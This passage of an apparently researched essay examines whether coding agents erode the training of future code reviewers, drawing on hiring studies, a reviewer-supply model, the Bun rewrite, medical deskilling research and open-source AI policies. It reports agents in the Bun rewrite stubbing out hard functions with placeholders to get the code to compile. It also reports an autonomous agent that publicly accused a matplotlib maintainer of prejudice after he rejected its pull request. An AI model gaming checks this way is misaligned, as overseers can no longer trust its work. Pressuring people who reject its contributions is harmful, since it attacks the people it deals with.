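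The 19% covers many occupations besides programming, including customer service. In the study's first version, from August 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. That peak came at the end of a hiring boom, so the fall would be smaller if measured from a more typical year. Garicano's essay also repeats a story from journalist Kevin Roose about a technology executive whose company had stopped hiring software engineers below mid-level, which typically requires three to seven years' experience.

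*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms that had adopted generative AI with other firms, using LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. Firms counted as adopters if they had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work, and 10,433 had done so by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters, while the trend for senior employment didn't change. Again, the fall was caused mainly by slower hiring.

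Firms that use AI without advertising for such a person count as non-adopters in this study. If these firms also hired fewer juniors, the true effect would be larger than 9%.

### Whether AI caused the decline

Interest rates explain very little of the employment gap in the payroll study, although economists at Google blamed them soon after the first version appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and some occupations are more sensitive to them than others. But in a sample of firms going back to 2018, young people's employment did 17.9 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates only changed that to 17.8 points. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms were more affected by changes in monetary policy.

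Another explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so over-hiring in technology can't explain all of it. But that check leaves out most programmers, so it doesn't help much with them. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison is more useful because it adjusts for what happened to juniors across each industry. Even so, the firms that adopted AI may have over-hired more than their competitors.

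Outsourcing doesn't seem to explain the broad pattern either, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Education matters much more, since adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the 17.9-point difference to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left a difference of 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. Some other cause may have hurt young graduates in general, or AI may be replacing the kind of work that graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The exposed and less exposed jobs had also followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

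Remote work is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in juniors' share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home, and that software development ranks near the top on both measures. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, taken separately, predicted similar falls in juniors' share. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from zero.

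They also found that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. They attribute this to juniors being harder to supervise and slower to learn remotely, which makes hiring them a worse investment.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the difference for young workers fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. But the two studies measure different things, since one counts young people in American jobs up to mid-2026 and the other looks at juniors' share of hiring in four countries up to 2025. Remote work also doesn't easily explain why young people's employment fell most where workers mainly use AI to do tasks for them, but held up where workers mainly use it to assist them.

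Junior hiring at firms that adopted AI began to fall about two years before Anthropic released Claude Code, so coding agents can't have started the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. In that case, hiring could recover if AI turns out to be less capable than the firms expected, but agents have since become good at much of that work.

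French firms also expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years, according to an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 firms reported by Genre and Parpais for the Banque de France. Economists at DG Trésor, part of the French Treasury, also see an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but warn that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

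AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring. For programmers in particular, nobody has separated its effect from those of remote work and the end of the technology boom. The supply of reviewers shrinks whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Bringing juniors back to the office could help if remote work is the problem, but it would do little good if the company has no work for them.

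### Fewer juniors, or less teaching for each

Payroll records don't show how much training juniors get. One company could hire half as many juniors and give each of them twice as much attention, while another hired as many as ever but stopped correcting their work. The second company might produce fewer reviewers, even though only the first company's payroll would suggest a problem.

Job advertisements give some idea of what the remaining juniors do, though they are only a rough guide to the work somebody does after a year in the job. At firms that adopted AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI can do became less common in advertisements for juniors after 2023. If juniors were moving up to harder work, as Rayo hopes, those advertisements should have started to include tasks that used to belong to seniors, but the researchers found no measurable shift of that kind. Juniors at these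 firms were promoted slightly more often.

Research on remote work offers better evidence on teaching itself. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues, who found that software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they sat near their coworkers. Their code also improved, and the youngest and newest engineers gained most. Ide adds that these engineers were later more likely to be hired away to better jobs, so the company that paid for their training lost some of the benefit, as one would expect from Becker's argument.

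AI could similarly reduce teaching by taking up senior engineers' time. Hiring figures would not show this problem at a company where juniors wait a week for a review, like the one in Chen and Stratton's interview.

### Companies that still want juniors

Some companies have decided to hire more juniors. In February 2026, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software jobs. It had rewritten the job descriptions so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

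Talking to customers could teach Dorota things that no agent would tell her, such as which other programs depend on the calendar standard, but it wouldn't give her much practice at finding faults in code. IBM's announcement was also about how many people it would hire, not how much training they would get.

IBM may expect to need experienced people in a few years and doubt that it can hire enough of them. Most companies would prefer that a competitor paid for the training. Garicano suggests that competitors could share the cost through joint training programmes, so that poaching matters less. Governments can also pay part of it, and he cites a scheme in Singapore that refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. Rayo mentions loans, or agreements under which trainees accept lower pay for some time after the training, but the junior pays in both cases.

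A shortage of reviewers would make training more valuable, but most of the extra value would go to the reviewers as higher pay. A company that trained a reviewer would have to match rivals' higher offers to keep them, so the shortage might not lead companies to train more people.

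## How many qualified reviewers there will be, and how many are needed

If open source and companies both train fewer people, the number of qualified reviewers will eventually fall. It could stay steady for years first, because most of today's reviewers learned before coding agents existed.

### How slowly a shortage would develop

Next year's reviewers are the ones who stay, plus the newcomers from several years ago who have now qualified. If qualifying takes five years:

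*reviewers next year = reviewers now × (1 − share who leave) + newcomers who joined five years earlier × share who qualify*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of projects has 1,000 reviewers and 10% of them leave each year. The projects attract 5,000 newcomers a year, and 2% of those become reviewers. Each year 100 reviewers leave and 100 newcomers qualify, so the total stays at 1,000.

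If agents halve the qualifying rate to 1%, starting with the next newcomers, the number who qualify each year won't change for five years, because everyone who will qualify in that time has already joined. After that, it falls to 50.

| Years after the change | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 950 |
| 10 | 795 |
| 15 | 674 |
| 25 | 561 |

The total approaches 500, where the 10% who leave would equal the 50 who qualify. Halving the number of newcomers would have the same effect as halving the qualifying rate. Xu and colleagues found that newcomer numbers were steady, which rules out a drop in newcomers but not a drop in the qualifying rate.

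A late response would also be slow to work. If the projects noticed the drop to 950 in year six and immediately restored the old qualifying rate, the newcomers who benefited would still need five years to qualify, so the total would keep falling until year 11, when it would be about 766.

We couldn't tell from a steady number of reviewers in December 2026 whether agents have damaged training. In this example, people who joined a project after Claude Code came out wouldn't qualify until 2030. Junior hiring began to fall in 2023, so the effects of that might appear from about 2028.

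A rise in departures would show up in head counts much sooner. If overwork raised the share of reviewers who leave each year from 10% to 15%, the total would drop to 950 after one year and to about 815 after five.

In the model, agents affect only new arrivals. If people halfway through their training also stopped learning, the decline would start earlier. But agents might help some people qualify in three years instead of five, and a shortage could raise reviewers' pay and lead more of them to stay. Testing people partway through their training would give projects an earlier warning than counting reviewers.

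### How much work there will be for them

Whether 500 reviewers would be too few depends on how much code they have to judge:

*reviewers needed = changes per year × share that need a person × hours per review ÷ hours each reviewer has*

In the same invented example, each reviewer has 100 hours a year. Agents then triple the number of changes, and automatic checks take over some of the reviewing.

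| Situation | Changes per year | Share that need a person | Hours per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 200,000 | All | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Agents triple the changes | 600,000 | All | 0.5 | 3,000 |
| Automatic checks handle two-thirds | 600,000 | One-third | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Automatic checks handle five-sixths | 600,000 | One-sixth | 0.5 | 500 |
| The same, but the remaining changes are harder | 600,000 | One-sixth | 1 | 1,000 |

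The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because the changes that are easiest to check automatically also tend to be the quickest for a person to review.

Review work seems to be growing so far. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams went from using little AI to using a lot. The median review took more than five times as long, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani points out that Faros sells to companies with this problem.

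Osmani also cites data from GitClear, another company that measures programmers' work. In its data, daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than their own output a year earlier. He concludes that reviewers now have four times as much code to read for about a tenth more value. That overstates the increase, because the fourfold figure compares AI users with non-users rather than with their own earlier output. If the people who adopted AI were already writing more code than their colleagues, reviewers' work has grown less than fourfold.

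Much of the new code may not need a qualified reviewer. Osmani writes that the right amount of review depends on what happens if the code breaks, how long it will last and how many people need to understand it. A program someone makes to sort their own holiday photos, for example, adds no work for reviewers. Demand for reviewers will grow fastest if agents mostly add to software that many people rely on.

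### The Bun rewrite

The largest well-documented example of one person supervising agents comes from Bun, the JavaScript program whose developers had clashed with Zig's AI ban. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using agents to translate the whole program, 535,496 lines without comments, from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

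Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. After one copy wrote code, two others reviewed it, seeing only the change and looking for reasons it was wrong. Another copy then applied their corrections. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

The final change added slightly more than a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, a fairly quick pace for careful review, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read it, which is more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but he mostly checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two. He also relied on Bun's existing tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. The agents' code had to pass every test, and nobody skipped or deleted any.

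The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed, and it fixed 128 bugs from the old version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which has an interest in the story, but Willison found evidence in July that his own copy of Claude Code was already running the new version.

A translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do, so this example doesn't show that one person could supervise a million lines of any code. Nobody has such a reference for a new feature, and Dorota's first calendar fix passed every test her project had. Sumner could also supervise the agents partly because he had once done the kind of work they were doing. He had written the first version of Bun himself, over a year, before language models could help.

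### Whether people will still need to read code

Many practitioners expect people to decide what software should do and how its parts should fit together, while agents and tests handle the individual lines. Sumner already worked somewhat like this. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, had it write the results into a guide, and generally corrected the agents' instructions instead of their code. When the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders to make the program compile, he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

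It helps if people can see whether the goal has been met. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one operator's experience with one platform. Testing changes on a private copy of the system worked well for behaviour the operator could observe. The clearest failures involved backups, monitoring and automatic recovery, where the operator depended on evidence produced by software. Dorota's one-hour guess had the same problem, since users would have seen only that the crash was gone.

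Others argue that human review will become unnecessary because people are slow and miss faults too, while automatic checks keep improving. The company that He and colleagues studied reduced human review without a visible fall in quality. Bun's move from Zig to Rust also automated part of a reviewer's job. In Zig, avoiding certain memory errors depended on careful programmers and on reviewers enforcing rules. Rust's compiler rejects many of those errors, although about 4% of Bun's Rust code is marked as exempt from some of the compiler's checks.

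Machine-checked proof can do more, because it can establish that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. But somebody has to get the specification right. If the specification contained the one-hour guess, a computer could prove that the calendar converter follows it, and the guess would still be wrong. Catching that mistake would require knowing the calendar standard, but might not require reading the code.

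Practitioners also disagree about how good AI reviewers are. According to one document in the collection that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, a commercial tool caught about 82% of planted bugs. According to another, such tools find style problems but miss faults that appear only when a system is busy.

The best argument for keeping people who can read code is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose, for illustration, that agents write code with 1,000 faults and an AI reviewer misses 10% of them, leaving 100. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would leave only 10 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but all 100 if it missed exactly the same faults. A person who missed 30% of faults, but for unrelated reasons, would leave 30, and so would be more useful than a second copy of the AI reviewer despite a miss rate three times as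 high.

Some of Bun's 19 faults fit this argument. One involved a check that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust removes it from the version that users get. Claude had put a necessary step inside the check, so a feature worked for developers but broke for some users. Two other copies of Claude had reviewed the code.

We can't tell whether they missed it because they shared a blind spot or because it was hard to see. Two people might also have missed it, and a different company's model might have caught it for much less than the cost of a person's time. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* also found extra AI reviewers useful, but the operator couldn't treat their reports as established fact.

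For software that many people depend on, this is a good reason to keep some people who can read code, but it doesn't show how many are needed. One was enough for the Bun rewrite, though he was the person who knew the program best.

### Supervisors who never did the work

Factories and power plants faced a similar problem decades ago. Bainbridge studied their operators, who monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers wanted to remove unreliable people from the system, but left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

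Those tasks needed skills that the operators no longer practised. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator could become an inexperienced one. When an operator had to take over, something had usually gone wrong, so the job needed more skill than normal. Bainbridge also thought that classroom teaching couldn't replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing whether their actions work.

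She noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. A plant could run well for years after it stopped producing skilled operators, because the old ones would still be there. The supply model shows the same effect numerically.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents and warns that people who use agents for a task may never develop the skills to oversee it. It adds that experts can also rely on agents too much, particularly just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

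Reviewing code is in some ways easier than running an industrial plant. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and the plant operators she described sometimes had only seconds to respond. A code reviewer can take a break, run the code again or come back to it after the weekend. But a plant operator usually finds out quickly when something has gone wrong, while a bad fix to calendar code might go unnoticed for a year.

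Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time on each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice from ordinary work.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

More recent measurements come from medicine, in the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues that Yao cites. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, then used it for some procedures and not others. The researchers compared 795 procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell by six percentage points.

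AI may have caused only part of that fall, or none of it. The patients in the two periods differed, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they know about. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the total number of procedures, including those with AI, nearly doubled to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats the result as an early signal that needs further testing.

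A later study is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure.

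The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI again. Most reviewers are closer to the Polish doctors, since they will probably keep using AI and only occasionally have to judge something alone.

Even regular use of AI doesn't necessarily reduce skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre, which found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding growths got better. Some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

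The Polish doctors were already fully trained, which is an important difference from new code reviewers. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. Their results are therefore evidence about whether experts lose a skill rather than whether beginners acquire one. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 procedures before the study.

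One small study did look at training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 procedures after training, all done without AI. Those who had trained with AI found precancerous growths in 35.5% of procedures, compared with 30.3% for the others. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so the three who trained with AI may have been better or more careful to begin with.

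If the result holds up, it is encouraging for AI that points things out to beginners. The trainees still handled the instrument and decided what they were looking at, with a supervisor present, for at least 500 procedures. An AI reviewer would be similar if it marked a suspicious line and let Dorota work out what was wrong.

### Projects that depend on one person

The model treats 1,000 reviewers as interchangeable, but much of a reviewer's knowledge is about particular code. There could therefore be enough reviewers in total even if many projects are about to lose the only person who understands them.

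A lot of open-source software already depends on a single maintainer. According to Open Source Security (2025), about half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code, have only one. BMann Consulting's *Open Source is one person* counts about 7 million such projects out of 11.8 million across many sources of open-source code. The problem is older than coding agents. Zimmermann's *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) found that a significant share of the packages that other software depends on had only one maintainer.

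*State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), an audit by Commit, a company that scores how far packages can be trusted, counted one maintainer for seven of the ten most downloaded packages on npm. However, the count probably reflects who can publish a new version rather than who understands the code. Commit lists only two maintainers for React, a library for building websites that many more people have worked on. Some single-maintainer packages are also tiny and rarely change, so they need little reviewing.

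When the only expert leaves a larger project, the software can keep working for a long time. The Third Bit's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes projects whose tests still pass but where none of the remaining contributors is confident enough to change anything important. Agents might help by explaining old code to a new maintainer, though they can't recover the reasons behind it if nobody wrote them down.

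If each maintainer has a 10% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces those who leave, a project with one maintainer has a 41% chance of having none after five years. The chance is 17% with two maintainers and about 1% with five. One more reviewer hardly changes a total of 1,000, but adding one to a project with a single maintainer cuts its five-year risk of losing everyone by more than half.

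## Rules and tools meant to keep learning opportunities for people

A project that depends on one maintainer can train a second only if newcomers still get practice there. To protect that practice from coding agents, some projects now have rules that reserve beginner tasks for people, require contributors to understand what they submit, or limit how much anyone can send in. Another approach is to give newcomers an AI tutor that helps them without solving the task.

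Most projects have no written rules about AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of 2,000 very popular GitHub projects, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions, while 83.3% allow or encourage it, usually with conditions.

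Helping people learn is rarely the main reason for the rules. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) studied the policies of 209 projects, chosen for variety rather than to represent open source as a whole. Of the 42 projects that ban AI contributions, 34 mention the burden on maintainers and 14 mention learning. Of the 34 that attach conditions to AI use, 30 mention the burden and 12 mention learning. Rules that save maintainers' time can still help people learn, but only if maintainers spend some of that time on learners.

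| Measure | What it protects for a newcomer | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI out of beginner tasks | Finding a first task | 6 of 209 projects (Robles and German) |
| Requiring people to check, test or understand AI's work | Learning from the task | 67.3% of 281 policies (Hora and colleagues) |
| Requiring approval before a pull request | Getting a maintainer's attention | 6 of 281 policies (Hora and colleagues) |
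| Limiting the number of pull requests | Getting a maintainer's attention | 3 of 281 policies (Hora and colleagues) |
| AI tutors that withhold solutions | Learning from the task | Neither survey counted them |

### LLVM's ban on AI for beginner tasks

LLVM, a large collection of software for building compilers, lets contributors use any tools they like but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a language model wrote before they ask anyone else to review it. They are fully accountable for the work and should be able to answer questions about it. Newcomers should start with changes small enough to understand completely.

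The policy also forbids anyone from using AI on a "good first issue". According to the policy, these issues are rarely urgent and exist so that newcomers can get to know the code. The ban includes experienced contributors, since a veteran who automates the fix also takes that opportunity from a newcomer.

On December 18, 2025, LLVM banned the use of AI to fix "good first issue" issues. LLVM already required contributors to check and understand generated code, but it had no special rule for beginner tasks until *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (Baeder, 2025) added one in a single paragraph. Baeder explained that these issues should help newcomers learn their way around and find easy work, so using AI to fix them "makes no sense". LLVM's members were already debating a longer policy, and a new draft had appeared the day before. The final version of that policy kept the ban and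 added that fully automating such a fix does little for the project.

Choosing tasks that aren't urgent partly answers McQuaid's objection that reserved bugs make software worse for its users. Users can wait more easily for a small speed improvement than for a fix to a crash like the one Dorota found.

However, the rule bars only AI from these tasks, so an experienced contributor can still do one by hand, as often happened before agents existed. The rule also covers only labelled issues, and most newcomers seem to have started on something else.

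### How LLVM's members argued over the policy

*Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities* (Savva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, analysed 195 replies in four public discussions of the policy, from May 2024 to February 2026. The most common concerns were protecting reviewers and holding contributors responsible for their work, each recorded 26 times. Including newcomers was a frequent theme in only one discussion, where one participant thought that, of its goals, the project would be most willing to compromise on being welcoming.

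Some core members opposed all AI contributions, while others wanted to judge only their quality. Savva argues that both those who rejected AI and those who accepted it with conditions were defending the exchange between reviewer and contributor that turns newcomers into experienced members. One participant asked how people who couldn't explain their code to reviewers would ever help maintain it.

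Members at the edge of the project were more worried about whether they could take part. Others had cited one recent graduate's AI-assisted pull request as an example of the problem. The graduate replied that they had spent days planning and reviewing it, blamed its faults on their own inexperience, and added a note saying they had used AI. LLVM's final rules seem to allow this kind of contribution, as long as it doesn't address a "good first issue".

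A non-programmer who wanted to contribute with AI asked whether people like them were a burden or could be useful. They could see why LLVM wanted contributors to understand their code, but pointed out that this would exclude them. Another participant argued that people come to own their code by working with reviewers, so a project shouldn't demand ownership before they start.

That argument has some merit, because Dorota didn't know about the calendar standard until a maintainer told her. But she could explain what her three lines did and why she had chosen an hour, so she could understand the correction. Somebody who couldn't follow the code at all would need much more teaching than most volunteers could give in a review.

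Savva's account includes only people who joined the discussion. Anyone whom the prospect of stricter rules had already put off probably isn't in it.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The dispute at matplotlib in February 2026 began with a task that Shambaugh, a maintainer, had prepared for a beginner. He had found a way to make part of the plotting library slightly faster. He described the solution and measured the improvement, which took longer than making the change himself would have. He did this so that somebody new to programming could make a real contribution, with help, where a mistake would do little harm.

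An agent under the account name crabby-rathbun then opened a pull request with the change. It ran on OpenClaw, autonomous agent software released only weeks earlier. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh answered in the thread that the project aimed to bring in new programmers and that its policies would change as AI improved.

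Matt writes in *Misaligned PRs* that the agent later apologised. In a later post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh writes that the person running the agent came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. They had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and left theirs running for six days after the attack.

The maintainers eventually decided they didn't want the change from anyone. The improvement depended too much on the machine running the code, and they thought it was too fragile to be worth the effort.

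Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now warns that the project will close AI-generated pull requests for good first issues. The project also offers newcomers a monthly meeting and a private chat room where they can get help with their first few pull requests. This help may matter more than the ban, since newcomers learn little from a reserved task if nobody answers their questions about it.

### Judging the code or its author

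About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. Many programmers believe that a project should judge code without regard to its author. Users benefit from faster code whoever wrote it, and maintainers can test code more easily than they can find out where it came from.

That principle makes sense for most contributions, but not for a task meant to train somebody. Shambaugh could have made the change himself in less time than he spent describing it, so the agent's version saved the project almost no time. Merging it would have taken the exercise away from newcomers. A newcomer's version might have been no faster, but the newcomer would have learned from writing it and might have contributed again.

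One commenter on Shambaugh's blog objected that a newcomer's work would have gone to waste too, since the maintainers didn't want the change in the end. Another replied that a person could have learned from the feedback. Both are right, but a rejection after days of work can drive a newcomer away. Maintainers can avoid some of these rejections by agreeing that they want a change before they offer it to a beginner.

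One of LLVM's regular members proposed a position between the two. They wouldn't care if "a room of monkeys with typewriters" had written the code, as long as the contributor stood by it and took part in the review. This suits ordinary contributions better than judging the code alone, because future reviewers learn a lot from the review discussion.

### Requiring people to explain their changes

Robles and German classify 34 projects as attaching conditions to AI use, and all 34 require contributors to understand their work. Contributors to the coding agent Pi may use AI to write code, but they must fully understand their changes and be able to explain them.

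Balepur and colleagues showed in their experiment that a maintainer can learn more from an explanation than from working code. A maintainer who asked Dorota why she chose one hour would quickly discover that she didn't know about the standard.

The weakness is that an agent can write the explanation too. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies forbid AI in comments, discussions or reviews, and some of these allow it in code. Such a rule doesn't help much if the maintainer can't tell who wrote the answer or has no time to ask the question.

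People can satisfy the rule without getting the practice Dorota got. A newcomer could have an agent write the fix, question the agent until everything made sense, and then explain the change well. That would be much better than submitting the fix unread, but the newcomer would get less practice at finding and fixing their own mistakes.

### Limiting what people can submit

Other rules protect the time that maintainers need for teaching. The maintainers of Kilo Code, a coding tool, ask contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once. Matplotlib's maintainers ask newcomers to finish their first pull request before opening another, so that they learn from the whole review.

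A limit like this would hardly affect Dorota, who sent in about fifteen pull requests a year. It would slow down someone who sent twenty in an afternoon, but it can't stop an agent that spreads its work across hundreds of projects.

Six of the projects that Robles and German studied, including the JavaScript checking tool ESLint, accept only work on issues that maintainers have already approved or discussed. This prevents some wasted effort on both sides. It also makes people talk to the maintainers before writing any code, which could restore some of the early contact that Averick thinks chatbots have removed. Under this rule, however, Dorota couldn't follow McQuaid's advice to simply fix a bug that annoyed her and send in the result.

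PocketBase, a program that provides the server side of an application, temporarily went much further because of AI spam and let only existing collaborators open pull requests. Anyone else with a fix could open an issue or discussion and link to their own copy of the code. This saves reviewing time, but all newcomers have to use this route, including those who have never used AI.

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has stricter rules on AI use for outsiders than for its maintainers, who may use AI as they see fit. Its developers write that agents have removed the effort that used to discourage careless contributions. They block people who submit obviously bad AI work from contributing again and add them to a public list that other projects can use.

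Ghostty's rules let maintainers use agents freely, which is reasonable because maintainers have already shown good judgment. But maintainers can also give agents the small bugs that newcomers would have fixed, and the rules don't prevent beginners from losing tasks this way. The list could also do lasting harm to a beginner who submits something careless in their first week but might have become a good contributor after a year.

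### Tutors that withhold the solution

A project could encourage newcomers to use AI for learning instead of keeping it away from them. Matplotlib lets people use it to understand existing code and get ideas for a solution. OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, lets contributors use AI privately to understand, debug and review code, but not to generate what they submit.

An AI tutor can apply a similar rule during the conversation by giving hints and refusing to write the answer. This worked well in the maths study by Bastani and colleagues, but a more recent experiment with programmers suggests that refusing to give the answer may not be enough.

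In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a team at Tsinghua University randomly assigned students to one of three systems built on the same language model. The first was an ordinary chatbot. The second acted as a teacher and didn't give complete solutions. The third had the same restriction but also gave students a place to write, run and debug code with the AI's help. Students practised in two sessions and took a test with two new problems a week later. Two expert programmers graded the code without knowing which system each student had used.

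| System | Students | Average score out of 100 | Students who mastered both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 17 | 61.5 | 17.6% |
| Tutor that withheld complete solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 11.1% |
| The same restriction, with a place to run code | 19 | 68.0 | 36.8% |

The differences in average score could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that students who had the tutor and could run code mastered more problems than those who had only the tutor, although the experiment was small and the team was testing its own system. The analysis also left out most of the 140 students who signed up. Some already knew the material, but others didn't finish, and students who finish several sessions may differ from those who don't.

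If the result holds up, it fits Shen and Tamkin's suggestion that programmers learn debugging from their own errors. A hint gives a student something to try, but the student also needs to find out whether it works. A tutor for newcomers should therefore let them run the project's code, see it fail and try again.

The same team tested a version without the coding tool on students learning to solve bar-exam-style legal problems. Students who worked with several AI characters in a structured exercise improved by 22.8 points, compared with 15.7 for those who used an ordinary chatbot. After four weeks the gap was smaller and, with only 18 students left in each group, could easily have been due to chance.

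Neither experiment included a group without AI, so we can't tell whether students learned more with any of these systems than they would have alone. The students also weren't joining a project. An AI tutor might help Dorota discover that her fix breaks the calendar standard, but only if it has information that the standard applies. It also can't vouch for her to the maintainers who will decide whether to give her write access.

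A newcomer could easily get around the restriction by opening an ordinary coding agent in another window, so these tutors will mostly help people who already want to learn.

### Whether projects can enforce the rules

In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) looked for disclosures of AI use in pull requests from January to September 2026. In the typical quantum computing project, 0.43% of pull requests contained one. The figure was 4.56% for a comparison group of other projects, even though all eight pull request forms the researchers checked from that group included a question about AI.

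Those numbers are almost certainly far below actual use. In a survey of the quantum software community, 715 of 917 people said they used AI for quantum tasks, though many may not have used it for pull requests. In Sabău's experiment, maintainers merged agent-written changes about as often when nobody mentioned AI as when Sabău disclosed it.

LLVM avoids part of the problem because its maintainers don't have to prove that someone used AI. If a pull request doesn't seem to follow the policy, they can paste a standard reply to ask why it deserves their time. They can also label it "extractive", meaning it takes more from the project than it gives, and eventually ask moderators to lock the conversation. But one participant in LLVM's discussions suspected that working out whether a pull request meets the standard often takes almost as long as reviewing it.

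This approach also doesn't help with good first issues, where any use of AI is a violation. If someone submits a clean three-line fix and can explain it, a maintainer usually can't tell whether an agent wrote it. Even LLVM's members argued over whether one merged pull request with undisclosed AI use had broken the rules.

The ban can still do some good even though it can't be enforced. Dorota would probably follow it if she read it, and write the fix herself. Experienced contributors can also learn from it that the maintainers would rather wait for a newcomer's fix than get one today. It will do much less to stop people who want a merged pull request for their CV.

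### People who rely on AI to take part

Strict rules can exclude some of the newcomers they are meant to protect. Zig bans language models even for translation, so contributors who struggle with English can't use them for help. LLVM and Matplotlib allow AI translation of pull request descriptions, and Matplotlib asks people to keep the result close to their own wording.

Permission to translate may not be enough, because translated text can look AI-written. The database project DuckDB warns that it may hide comments without telling the author if it believes AI wrote them. A contributor who had thought carefully about a problem in Portuguese could lose the chance to discuss it because the translation sounded too smooth.

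LLVM's ban on using agents for issues labelled "good first issue" makes no exception for disability. Suppose an injury prevents an experienced programmer from typing for long, so she tells an agent exactly what to write and checks every line. She could meet LLVM's general requirements but still couldn't use the agent on one of these issues. She could start on an unlabelled issue instead, which might not be much of a hardship for an expert but would be for a beginner with the same injury.

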